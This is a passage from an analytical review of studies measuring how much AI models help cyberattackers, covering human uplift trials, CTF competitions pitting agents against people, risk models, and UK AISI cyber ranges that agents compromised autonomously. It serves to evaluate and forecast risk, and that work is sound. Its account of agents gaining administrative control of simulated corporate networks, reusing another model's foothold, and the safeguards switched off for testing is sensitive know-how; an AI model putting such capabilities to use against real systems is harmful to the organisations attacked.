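| 30 points | 40 | 66 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power. Detecting an 18-point effect in a single tier at that power would take nearly 400 people, more than twice the number in the whole RAND trial. It would be hard to recruit that many people, particularly experts, for a full day's work.

A collection of small trials would also overstate the uplift if only the significant results got attention. With 40 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 22 points to be significant. If the true effect is 18 points, every significant estimate in that direction will be too large.

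Researchers can recruit fewer participants if they look only for large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in performance as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. That threshold makes sense when few people succeed without the model, but a completion rate already above 20% can't increase fivefold because it would exceed 100%. On an easy task, a trial designed to detect a fivefold increase would miss an effect of 18 percentage points, which could mean many more successful attackers.

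### Understanding a program

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues studied a narrower skill, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to analyse malicious software. The study recruited 24 novices and 24 experts, and each person worked on two programs, with a model available for one of them. They randomised the order of the programs and which one came with the model, so practice should not favour the model as it might have in Meta's trial.

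Participants could read the program's code but not run it. Afterwards they explained how the program worked and how to obtain the hidden flag. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points. Dividing each score by the minutes spent gave an "understanding rate".

With a model, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% before rounding (p = 0.03). The experts' rate did not change significantly. The models, GPT-4o and others of about the same age, were older than most of those in the RAND trial.

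Basque and colleagues report that novices with a model reached expert levels of understanding, because their rate did not differ significantly from the experts'. With 24 people in each group, however, the experts could still have been considerably better. Concluding that a model gives no uplift because a small trial found no significant effect has the same weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test in such cases. Researchers first decide how small a difference would be unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Basque and colleagues' study gives stronger evidence that novices improved than that they caught up with experts.

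The novices also had some experience. They reported an average of two years of reverse engineering, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used language models for this work. People with no training might gain less because they couldn't recognise a wrong explanation, or more because they had more room to improve.

EURECOM, a French research centre whose staff took part in the study, reports that in about 20% of sessions a model's suggestion led someone to pursue a false idea, such as a flaw that didn't exist, and that these people took up to twice as long as a result. Models were much better at recognising standard algorithms, and helped participants identify them up to 2.4 times as fast. But an attacker also needs to find a real flaw. Of the AI features, only requests to identify flaws were associated with lower understanding.

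Participants who asked for a summary the first time they opened a section of code had an understanding rate about 63% higher than those who asked repeatedly or later. But participants chose when to ask, so this comparison has the same problem as the NeuroGrid results. Better analysts may be more likely to ask early. Researchers would have to assign the habit at random to find out whether it helps.

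The lack of a clear gain for experts fits with Meta's trial and with a METR trial that EURECOM cites. In the METR trial, experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly when they could use early-2025 AI tools. EURECOM attributes the lack of gain to the time experts spend checking and correcting the model's output, which cancels out the time they save elsewhere. That may change as models make fewer mistakes.

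### Two ways to read a null result

The trials of whole attacks found no statistically significant uplift in most comparisons. This may mean that the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 did little to help attackers complete an attack. RAND's harder chains are the best evidence for this, because almost nobody with a model finished them. The easiest chain is much weaker evidence, because the trial could have missed even a large improvement there.

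A biology trial gives some independent support for this reading. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a preregistered, randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (P = 0.759). These percentages match 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. The ratio of the first rate to the second has an approximate 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8, so a fivefold increase is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a doubling.

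Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Wrong advice is therefore a partial explanation for the null result, and better models could correct it. Some people had attributed the result to the practical skills that laboratory work requires and text can't teach. Cyberattacks may depend even less on such skills, because a model connected to a computer can type the commands itself.

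The other reading is that the trials were too small and tested models that newer ones soon replaced. The calculations above support the point about size. On the second point, the RAND trial used models available in August 2025, and RAND published the results in May 2026. Estimates of the doubling time for cyber time horizons range from 4.7 to 5.7 months, so the length of task that models can handle would have grown three- to fourfold between those dates. When RAND gave the same challenges to agents with newer models, the agents solved all of them, but that test had no human participants and so did not measure uplift.

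The two readings can both be correct, because one is about the models in the trial and the other is about what people conclude about later models. A null result with chatbots from 2025 gives little reassurance to a company deciding whether to release a model in 2026. The company also can't assume that a newer model gives a large uplift just because the old trial could have missed one.

To deal with the delay, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to estimate how uplift changes with a model's scores on standard tests, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new human trial when the prediction crosses a set threshold or needs checking. This would be much faster than repeating every trial, but it needs a good number of comparable trials to start from. Of the nine evaluations on their list, the five with a numerical uplift ratio all concern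 biological threats. Even with enough cyber trials, a relationship estimated from people using chatbots might not hold for people using agents, because an agent can do much of the work that chatbot users do themselves.

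## Agents that prompt themselves, compared with people, 2026

An agent writes its own prompts and runs its own commands, while a chatbot's user has to do both. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes an early trial in which Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions and gave it little help beyond installing software. In one competition, Claude solved 11 of 20 challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten, which put it in fourth place.

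To find out how much a model's results depend on the person steering it, researchers need people and agents to attempt the same tasks with the same models.

### People with an assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) used a design close to this one. The researchers, from IBM and the American university William & Mary, held a 24-hour CTF competition with 17 challenges worth 7,700 points in total. The challenges were new, so the models couldn't have seen published solutions. Of the 95 people who entered, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that offered three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5). The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

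Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work by trial and error with the assistant. In practice they mostly delegated, often by pasting in a whole challenge and asking for the solution. Most had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but the median time between the assistant's suggestion and the participant's message with the output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions before trying them. They were mainly copying text between the model and the computer, which a program could have done.

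Participants with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear, compared with 27% for inexperienced users. They also used recognised prompting techniques more often, in 66% of cases compared with 23%. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context limited people more often than the model's reasoning did.

That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than ten probably knows a fair amount about security as well as prompting. One coder classified all the messages. When that person relabelled 50 of the conversations three weeks later, positive agreement with the first labels was 0.74, so small differences in these percentages mean little.

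Inexperienced users also accounted for 91% of the assistant's refusals. Some had worded a request so that it looked like an attempt to steal personal data. The researchers report that agents working on the same challenges did not have this problem. How often a model refuses therefore depends partly on who writes the request, which may also be true of the refusals in RAND's trial.

The most successful participants told the assistant what they noticed, what they suspected and what error messages they saw. High-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early, when easy points were available, and to break harder ones into parts later. Weaker teams started with specific questions and delegated more over time.

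Some novices asked again when an answer failed. In the weakest teams, 23% of whole-challenge requests were followed immediately by another request for the same challenge. These novices added no information and stayed in the same conversation, so the earlier failures were still in the model's context when it tried again. Tang and colleagues report that these retries succeeded 13% of the time, compared with the novices' average of 27%. But their appendix defines the 13% as the share of retries that occurred in a failed task, so it isn't clear that retrying did worse than average.

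Other novices used the assistant to learn. User 21, who reported no experience in any of the subjects, kept asking for explanations and used the answers to set the assistant new tasks. This participant solved several challenges and finished second among the players with no experience, but said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent framework gave a first-time CTF player structure and an overview of the task. That player was already a skilled IT professional, so the case is weak evidence about people without a technical background. Neither case shows how common such learning is.

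### Agents on the same challenges

Tang and colleagues gave the same 17 challenges to four agents, running each one on all three models that participants could use. The agents were Claude Code, a company's security agent that had done well in an earlier competition, and two research agents built for CTFs. The table shows how many challenges each of the 12 configurations solved.

| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
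|---|---|---|---|
| Company's agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The company's agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It cost $96.32 in model fees ($95.32 in another part of the study). Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, level with the third-place team.

Tang and colleagues say the best agent needed about four hours. Their average times for each type of challenge add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17, so the four-hour figure probably leaves out most of the time spent on failures.

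The agents had some advantages besides writing their own prompts. They got up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time, and they could run commands and install tools. The researchers tried six versions of the instructions for Claude Code and reported the best. The developers of the company's agent ran it themselves. The gap between agents and people therefore reflects more than the effect of bad prompts. Giving novices requests written by experts, with the same chat assistant, would test that effect more directly.

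Still, the result is good evidence that a chat trial can understate what a model makes possible. The participants could use Sonnet 4.5 throughout, yet all but one of the human teams finished behind an agent that used the same model.

People could also improve on the agents' results. On one hard hardware challenge, a team that added its own knowledge to its prompts solved the first part, which was further than any agent got. After the competition, the developers of the company's agent returned to its five unsolved challenges and gave it occasional hints and practical fixes. It solved two more, raising its score to 5,700, above every human team. On one of the two, a person stopped the agent from repeatedly trying to open a program that needed a screen, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and told it to examine more of the code. The helpers had extra time and knew which challenges the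 agent had failed, so 5,700 isn't a fair competition score, but the result does show that a little expert advice can help a stuck agent solve a challenge.

The study gives weaker evidence that people are better at some kinds of challenge. It reports a human lead of 10.47 percentage points in reverse engineering, but that figure is the sum of the differences on three challenges. The average lead is about 3.5 points. The comparison also includes all the weak agent configurations. The two best agents each solved two of the three challenges, and no more than 35% of human teams solved any one of them.

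### RAND's re-test

RAND's re-test, which Sperisen and colleagues published in June 2026, seems to show the same result more dramatically. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge from the original trial in under an hour, including those that almost no one with a chatbot had solved. The model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stopped responding.

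The re-test used newer models, available in April 2026, as well as closing the loop, so it doesn't show whether closing the loop made the difference. A novice using one of those models in an ordinary chat window might also have succeeded.

The people also changed, because RAND's own researchers ran Claude Code instead of a new group of randomly assigned novices. Sperisen and colleagues say that anyone able to install the software can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, given how little the researchers had to do, but they knew the challenges could be solved and could recognise when a process had hung. A novice might wait for hours on a hung process, or give up after a failed installation.

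One model also found and used progress that a different model had left behind on a target system, which saved it time and money. This can't explain how the earlier model made that progress, so it doesn't undermine the whole result, but some of the times and costs may be too low for an attack on an untouched system. Sperisen and colleagues treat the reuse as a finding, because an attacker's agent could do the same on a real system whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

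According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, the security company Forescout re-tested whether a person with little experience could find and exploit flaws with AI. It changed both the model and the feedback loop from its test a year earlier, replacing chat with agents that had access to a command line. This time, some public models succeeded without elaborate prompts, though only a few handled the harder tasks well.

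### Separating the model from the loop

An experiment could separate the two by testing old and new models, each as a chatbot and as an agent, on fresh copies of the same tasks. The following success rates are invented.

| If the main cause is | Old chatbot | Old agent | New chatbot | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newer model | 5% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| The closed loop | 5% | 90% | 10% | 95% |
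| The two in combination | 5% | 10% | 10% | 95% |

RAND has results only for the first and last columns, which are the same in all three rows. The middle columns would show which explanation is right. The combined effect is the gain from the loop with the new model minus the gain from the loop with the old one:

(new agent − new chatbot) − (old agent − old chatbot).

This is zero in the first two rows and 80 percentage points in the third.

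A chatbot can't act on the target, so the experiment needs people to relay its commands. Researchers should randomly assign novices to the four conditions and add a fifth group with only the internet, so they can calculate uplift. Another version, in which a program runs every chatbot suggestion and returns the output, would show how much of the chatbot's disadvantage comes from the people relaying its commands.

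Such a trial could be small if the effects are as large as RAND's results suggest. With ten people per group, it would have about a 96% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 90%. Detecting smaller differences would require groups of the size calculated for the earlier trials. The researchers should also fix the token budget or test several budgets, as in UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, because otherwise an agent might do better only because it used more tokens.

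The competition at William & Mary covers part of this design, and its results support the third row. Replacing the weakest agent with the strongest added nine solved challenges with Sonnet 4.5 but only two with Haiku 3.5. A good loop seems to need a capable model. If so, nobody can assign fixed shares of the improvement to the loop and the model. The evidence is limited because the agents differed in many ways and there were only 17 challenges.

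*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that autonomous agents and hybrid teams, in which people steered agents, completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing than human-led teams did in the 2025 CSAW student competition. This fits the idea that the feedback loop matters. But the teams chose how to work, and the rules offered extra credit for autonomy, so the more ambitious teams may have chosen agents.

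The scaffold can matter less for some of the newest models. In *Cyber Model Arena*, a public ranking by the security company Wiz, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 77.2% with one scaffold and 77.0% with another. Wiz says other models' results vary substantially with the scaffold, so it ranks each pairing of model and scaffold. The scaffold appears to have mattered a good deal in a test on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports that a new scaffold, ARTEMIS, ranked above nine of ten professionals at finding flaws, while existing scaffolds such as Codex did less well.

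### Who gains most in NeuroGrid

The NeuroGrid competition of November 2025 was much larger than any of these experiments, but reports of its results conflict. Help Net Security reported that the advantage from AI was greatest among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported nearly the opposite. Both articles drew on an analysis in which Hack The Box, the training company that ran the event, compared human-only teams with AI-agent teams.

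Hack The Box's briefing *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives two measures that move in opposite directions. Each figure in the table is the AI teams' result divided by the human-only teams' result.

| Teams compared | Solve rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Weaker teams gain the most in solve rate, while elite teams gain the most in speed. A Hack The Box press release presented the speed figures as "output", with up to 4.1 times more for elite teams, but this figure measures how fast they solved challenges rather than how many they solved. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

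Solve rates can't exceed 100%, so if strong human teams already solve half of the challenges, an AI team can at most double their rate, while its speed can keep rising. The speed figures also include only teams that solved the challenge, so, as in the RAND trial, extra solves by slow teams can make the AI group look slower. This could partly explain why, as Mitchell reports, the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. Hack The Box blames unproductive loops and poor oversight, which may also have contributed.

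Even the solve rate depends on how it is calculated. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Including the teams that completed none would lower these averages to roughly 20% and 7% and raise the ratio to about 2.7. Hack The Box gets 3.2 by calculating a ratio for each challenge and averaging the ratios. With that method, a hard challenge solved by 4% of AI teams and 1% of human teams counts twice as much as an easy one solved by 60% and 30%.

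Measuring the gain in percentage points instead of as a ratio also changes which tasks seem to benefit most. The ratio peaked at 3.89 on medium-difficulty challenges and was 2.40 on very easy ones. But on the very easy challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 42.6% and the human-only teams' was 19.1%. This 23.5-point gap is probably the largest at any difficulty level, because few human teams solved anything harder.

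These figures don't measure how much a given team would gain from using an agent, because the teams chose their own category. If Hack The Box took percentiles within each category, the top 5% of the 120 AI teams was only six teams. The strongest AI teams included specialists who build hacking agents professionally. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the developers of one such agent, reports that it solved 15 challenges in the first hour, while more than a quarter of the active AI teams solved none in three days. Comparing those six teams with the best 48 human teams doesn't show how much faster a strong human team would become with an ordinary agent.

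Strong teams may also be quicker to adopt agents. In a 2026 competition for company teams, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* found accounts designated for AI agents on 17 of the top 25 teams but on only 33 of the top 100. Hack The Box warns that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of all flags, although people could have used AI through their own accounts.

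### Whether uplift to a person still matters

Some analysts now regard the person using the model as secondary. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on tests of 18 models, says in a heading that "The Model Has Become the Attacker". If an agent can complete an attack after a short instruction, a trial with human participants is a slow and expensive way to learn roughly what the agent's own score would show. Such a trial can also understate the danger, as the results with Sonnet 4.5 suggest. Uplift on a single task also doesn't measure how many attacks one person can launch. If one person used an agent with a 10% success rate against fifty targets, it would be expected to break into five.

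It is also getting harder to find a comparison group willing to work without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a proposal for new human trials, cites a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they had withheld some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The proposal suggests comparing people who use current AI with people who use the next generation. This would suit a company deciding whether to release a new model, since attackers already have the old ones. But each comparison could show only a modest gain while the total became large. If each of five successive models improved people's success by a factor of 1.25, their success would roughly triple overall.

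One argument for keeping a person involved is that agents can get stuck. SC Media describes a test in which an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding a flaw, while a human analyst who searched more broadly gained full access in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that human direction combined with AI execution currently works best. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 made the stronger claim that AI couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without people. AISI's later results on simulated networks have weakened that claim, but they don't show that people no longer help.

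A better argument for keeping the measure is that, unlike an agent's score, it subtracts what people could already do. Companies also still use uplift in their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a cyber threshold that depends on "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person, and criticizes the framework for not specifying how much uplift is material. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses agents' CTF results as a proxy for the help that AI gives human attackers, and assesses autonomous attacks separately.

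The two positions are easier to reconcile if a person's contribution is mostly to start the agent. Uplift is then approximately

U = a × s − b,

where a is the share of people who can get the agent running on the right goal, s is its success rate and b is those people's success rate without AI. Suppose half of all novices can start an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and 2% of them would succeed unaided. The uplift is 43 percentage points. If every expert can start it and 60% would succeed anyway, the uplift for experts is 30 points.

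For RAND's harder challenges, the re-test suggests that *s* is high, and the original trial found *b* close to zero. The main unknown is *a*, which a short trial that gives novices an installation guide could measure. The formula assumes that people neither help nor hinder the agent once it is running. The true figure would be higher if experts helped a stuck agent and lower if novices interrupted a working one.

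It also leaves out how often people attack and how much damage they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes these by defining uplift as expected harm with AI divided by expected harm without it. This definition works whether a person or an agent does most of the hacking. The numbers are hard to find, and so far they come from expert judgement and from language models imitating experts.

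## From solved tests to defended networks, 2025 to December 2026

A novice with a capable agent still has to want to attack someone, pick a target and get past its defenders. Lukošiūtė and Swanda complained in 2025 that research on models' hacking ability mostly ignored these factors. Many papers presented a solved task as direct evidence of risk, although a score is weak evidence of whether attackers will use the model or how much harm they will do with it.

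A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works. But adoption also depends on what the model costs, how much skill it takes to use, how many victims one person can attack with it and whether it gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

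Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to adversarial examples as an earlier threat that researchers studied but attackers largely ignored. These are small, calculated changes to an image that make a recognition program misread it. A 2013 paper on them has more than 18,000 citations, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking absence of documented cases in which someone used them to harm a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

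In their phishing example, one industry group's count of attacks rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributes to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away website addresses. If losing free addresses had such a large effect, the supply of addresses probably limited attackers more than the quality of their emails did. Fraudsters may not even want convincing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that an implausible message saves a fraudster time because only the most gullible people reply.

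The phishing counts would not change, though, if fraudsters sent the same number of emails but fooled more people with each one, or if they did the same work at lower cost.

The main argument for capability tests is that they give early warning. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before any crime figures exist, and if it waits for them, it learns of the danger only after people have been harmed. Company frameworks follow this principle when they require extra safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that a high score makes criminal use more likely, but they object to treating the score as a measure of how much risk there is.

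An early warning can be useful without being a forecast, but it has to be right fairly often. The warning about fluent phishing emails looks like a false alarm, judging by the counts for 2023. False alarms can do harm because safeguards can also block help for people who defend networks. To avoid false alarms, evaluators need to know what currently stops attackers and test for that.

### The step that stops an attack

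Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tried to find those obstacles. The Google DeepMind researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had collected from over 20 countries. They used these and other incident records to choose seven typical attack patterns. They compare this selection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, but it tracks the cost of attacking.

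They then divided each pattern into stages and considered how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against more targets. A bottleneck is a stage where attackers struggle and defenders have a good chance of stopping them. The researchers argue that the main danger of AI is that it could let attackers get through bottlenecks with little time, effort or knowledge.

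Simple multiplication shows why bottlenecks matter so much. If an attack needs every one of its steps, and the steps succeed independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

P(whole attack) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Raising one step's probability of success from 0.9 to 1.0 multiplies the attack's overall probability of success by 1.0/0.9, a gain of 11%. Raising another step's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the overall probability. The table applies both changes to an invented attack with three steps.

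| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average of the steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| Better at step 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 5.0% |
| Better at step 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 9.0% |

The two improved models have the same average score, but one completes the attack almost twice as often. A benchmark that averages over many skills can't show this difference.

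Time works similarly. Suppose a phishing campaign takes 50 hours, and writing the emails takes one of them. A model that writes them instantly lets the fraudster run only about 2% more campaigns.

An attacker who can't get past a bottleneck may find another route, so a step that looks essential in one pattern of attack may be avoidable in practice. The records also reflect what AI could do at the time. If attackers never tried a model on a difficult stage because it was useless there, we can learn little from their attempts about what will happen once a model gets good at it.

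Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges covering different stages of an attack. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them at least once, including four of the 28 medium challenges but none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 16% of all 1,270 runs. The researchers concluded that models of that time could make attackers faster and let them attack more targets, but could not carry out a whole attack or give much help with a serious one.

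The model is long out of date, but the study's criticism of other tests remains more relevant. Evaluators had concentrated on finding and exploiting flaws and paid less attention to whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access to a system.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Even a good estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds leaves out the number of attacks and the damage they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, combines all of these in nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model estimates

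expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminals each attempt 10 attacks a year, that 2% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. Expected damage is $1 million a year. Now suppose that AI raises the number of criminals by 20%, the number of attacks each one attempts by 50%, the success rate by 50% and the damage per success by 10%. Expected damage rises to $2.97 million a year. A study that measured only the success rate would report a 50% increase, even though expected damage had almost tripled.

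The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on security companies' intelligence and past incidents. To estimate how the factors would change as AI improved, they used scores on two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of CTFs, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software.

No fixed formula converts a benchmark score into numbers of attackers or dollars of damage, so people had to estimate the conversion. Nine security experts estimated how the factors for one of the nine kinds of attack would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. They discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models acting as experts produced estimates for the other kinds of attack, and a human expert checked these for implausible values. A simulation then drew many random combinations from the estimates to show the range of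 possible damage.

The experts' answers suggest that a benchmark can help more with estimating chances of success than with estimating numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts or amounts of damage. They disagreed much more about those last three inputs. Part of the difference is mathematical, because a probability can't go above 1 and an estimate of attackers has no upper limit. But solving a difficult puzzle is also clearly related to breaking into a computer, whereas a benchmark contains no information about how many people want to break into one. The experts also disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder, which is where a forecast of dangerous abilities would be most useful.

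The language models' estimates of the chances of success closely tracked the human experts' estimates. For the other factors, the models' estimates of uplift were often much lower. Agreement between the two groups would not show that either was right, because language models are trained on much of what experts have written.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and a rough calculation supports their caution. If each of the four increases in the invented example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the combined increase could be wrong by a factor of four. An estimated tripling of damage could then mean anything from a 25% fall to a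 twelvefold rise.

Once models can solve all of a benchmark, the method would also predict the same damage for each of them, even if one were far more capable. It needs harder tests as models improve, ideally ones like AISI's cyber ranges, which join many steps together and directly measure the success of a whole attack.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In May, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a network that imitates a small, weakly defended company. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the new version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while an earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model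 had completed it.

AISI had deliberately left a route through The Last Ones. This made failures easy to interpret, because a model that didn't finish had missed a route that existed. It also made the range a poor guide to how a model would perform against a well-run company, whose staff try not to leave such routes.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next test had no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed its design. The network had separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections included a special workstation for administrators, secured internal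 traffic and software that monitored each machine for suspicious activity.

The agents started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering one piece of secret data. AISI gave them only this objective. The table shows the results that Help Net Security and Constantin (2026) report in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

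| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault in the computing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one. A useful comparison would use the time a human team takes to break in.

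The model succeeded in all twelve runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate on that network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. We cannot tell from these runs how often it would succeed on networks with other designs, and more runs on Zero Energy would not help.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. According to Thesis9, AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run. With a cap of 50 million, it would have failed at least half of its runs, and AISI might have called it promising instead of reporting a perfect score.

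The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. When known techniques failed, the agents formed hypotheses about how a system behaved, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This is a different ability from following a known procedure accurately, and it matters more against a network with no obvious mistakes.

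But Zero Energy contained one serious mistake. A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the external machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker already has a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in.

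Real networks also contain configuration errors, so the fault doesn't make the test unrealistic. But it does weaken one comparison between the models and human experts. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the objective. The NCSC reviewed the design, where a fault in the finished router might not appear, so the models' success doesn't necessarily mean they outdid the reviewers.

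AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one inside. A failure on the corrected version will be hard to interpret, at least at first, because nobody will know whether any attack route remains.

### Which way the other limits point

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' ability on this range, because better software around the model, a larger budget or an expert's guidance could have improved the results. Every run had already succeeded, so the improvement would have been in time and cost. The phrase doesn't apply to attacks on real companies, because several features of the test made it easier than a real attack.

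The test's most important limitation is that nobody was monitoring the network, so it could not show whether a security team would have stopped the intrusion. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other features could have made the agents' task harder. The network had no cloud services or real users, which gave the agents fewer systems to attack and nobody to deceive. They also had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. These advantages and disadvantages cannot be added up to give a success rate against an ordinary company.

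Speed would matter if the range had defenders, even between two models that never fail without them. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would escape about 11% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours about 45%, and one as short as the fastest run about 76%. GPT-6.2 Astra would then escape about four times as often as its predecessor, a difference that the measured success rates don't show. The 5% is invented, and a faster agent might also be easier to detect in any given hour. Measuring the real figure would require a range with a security team on duty.

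AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on risky security work and reserves a more permissive version for approved users, whom it monitors. Members of the public therefore couldn't expect the same help that AISI's agents got.

AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. For a novice, the help would depend mainly on being able to obtain an unrestricted model and run it.

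Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers one of the gaps because it describes tests on real products. Models had to find undisclosed flaws in software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none solved | none solved |

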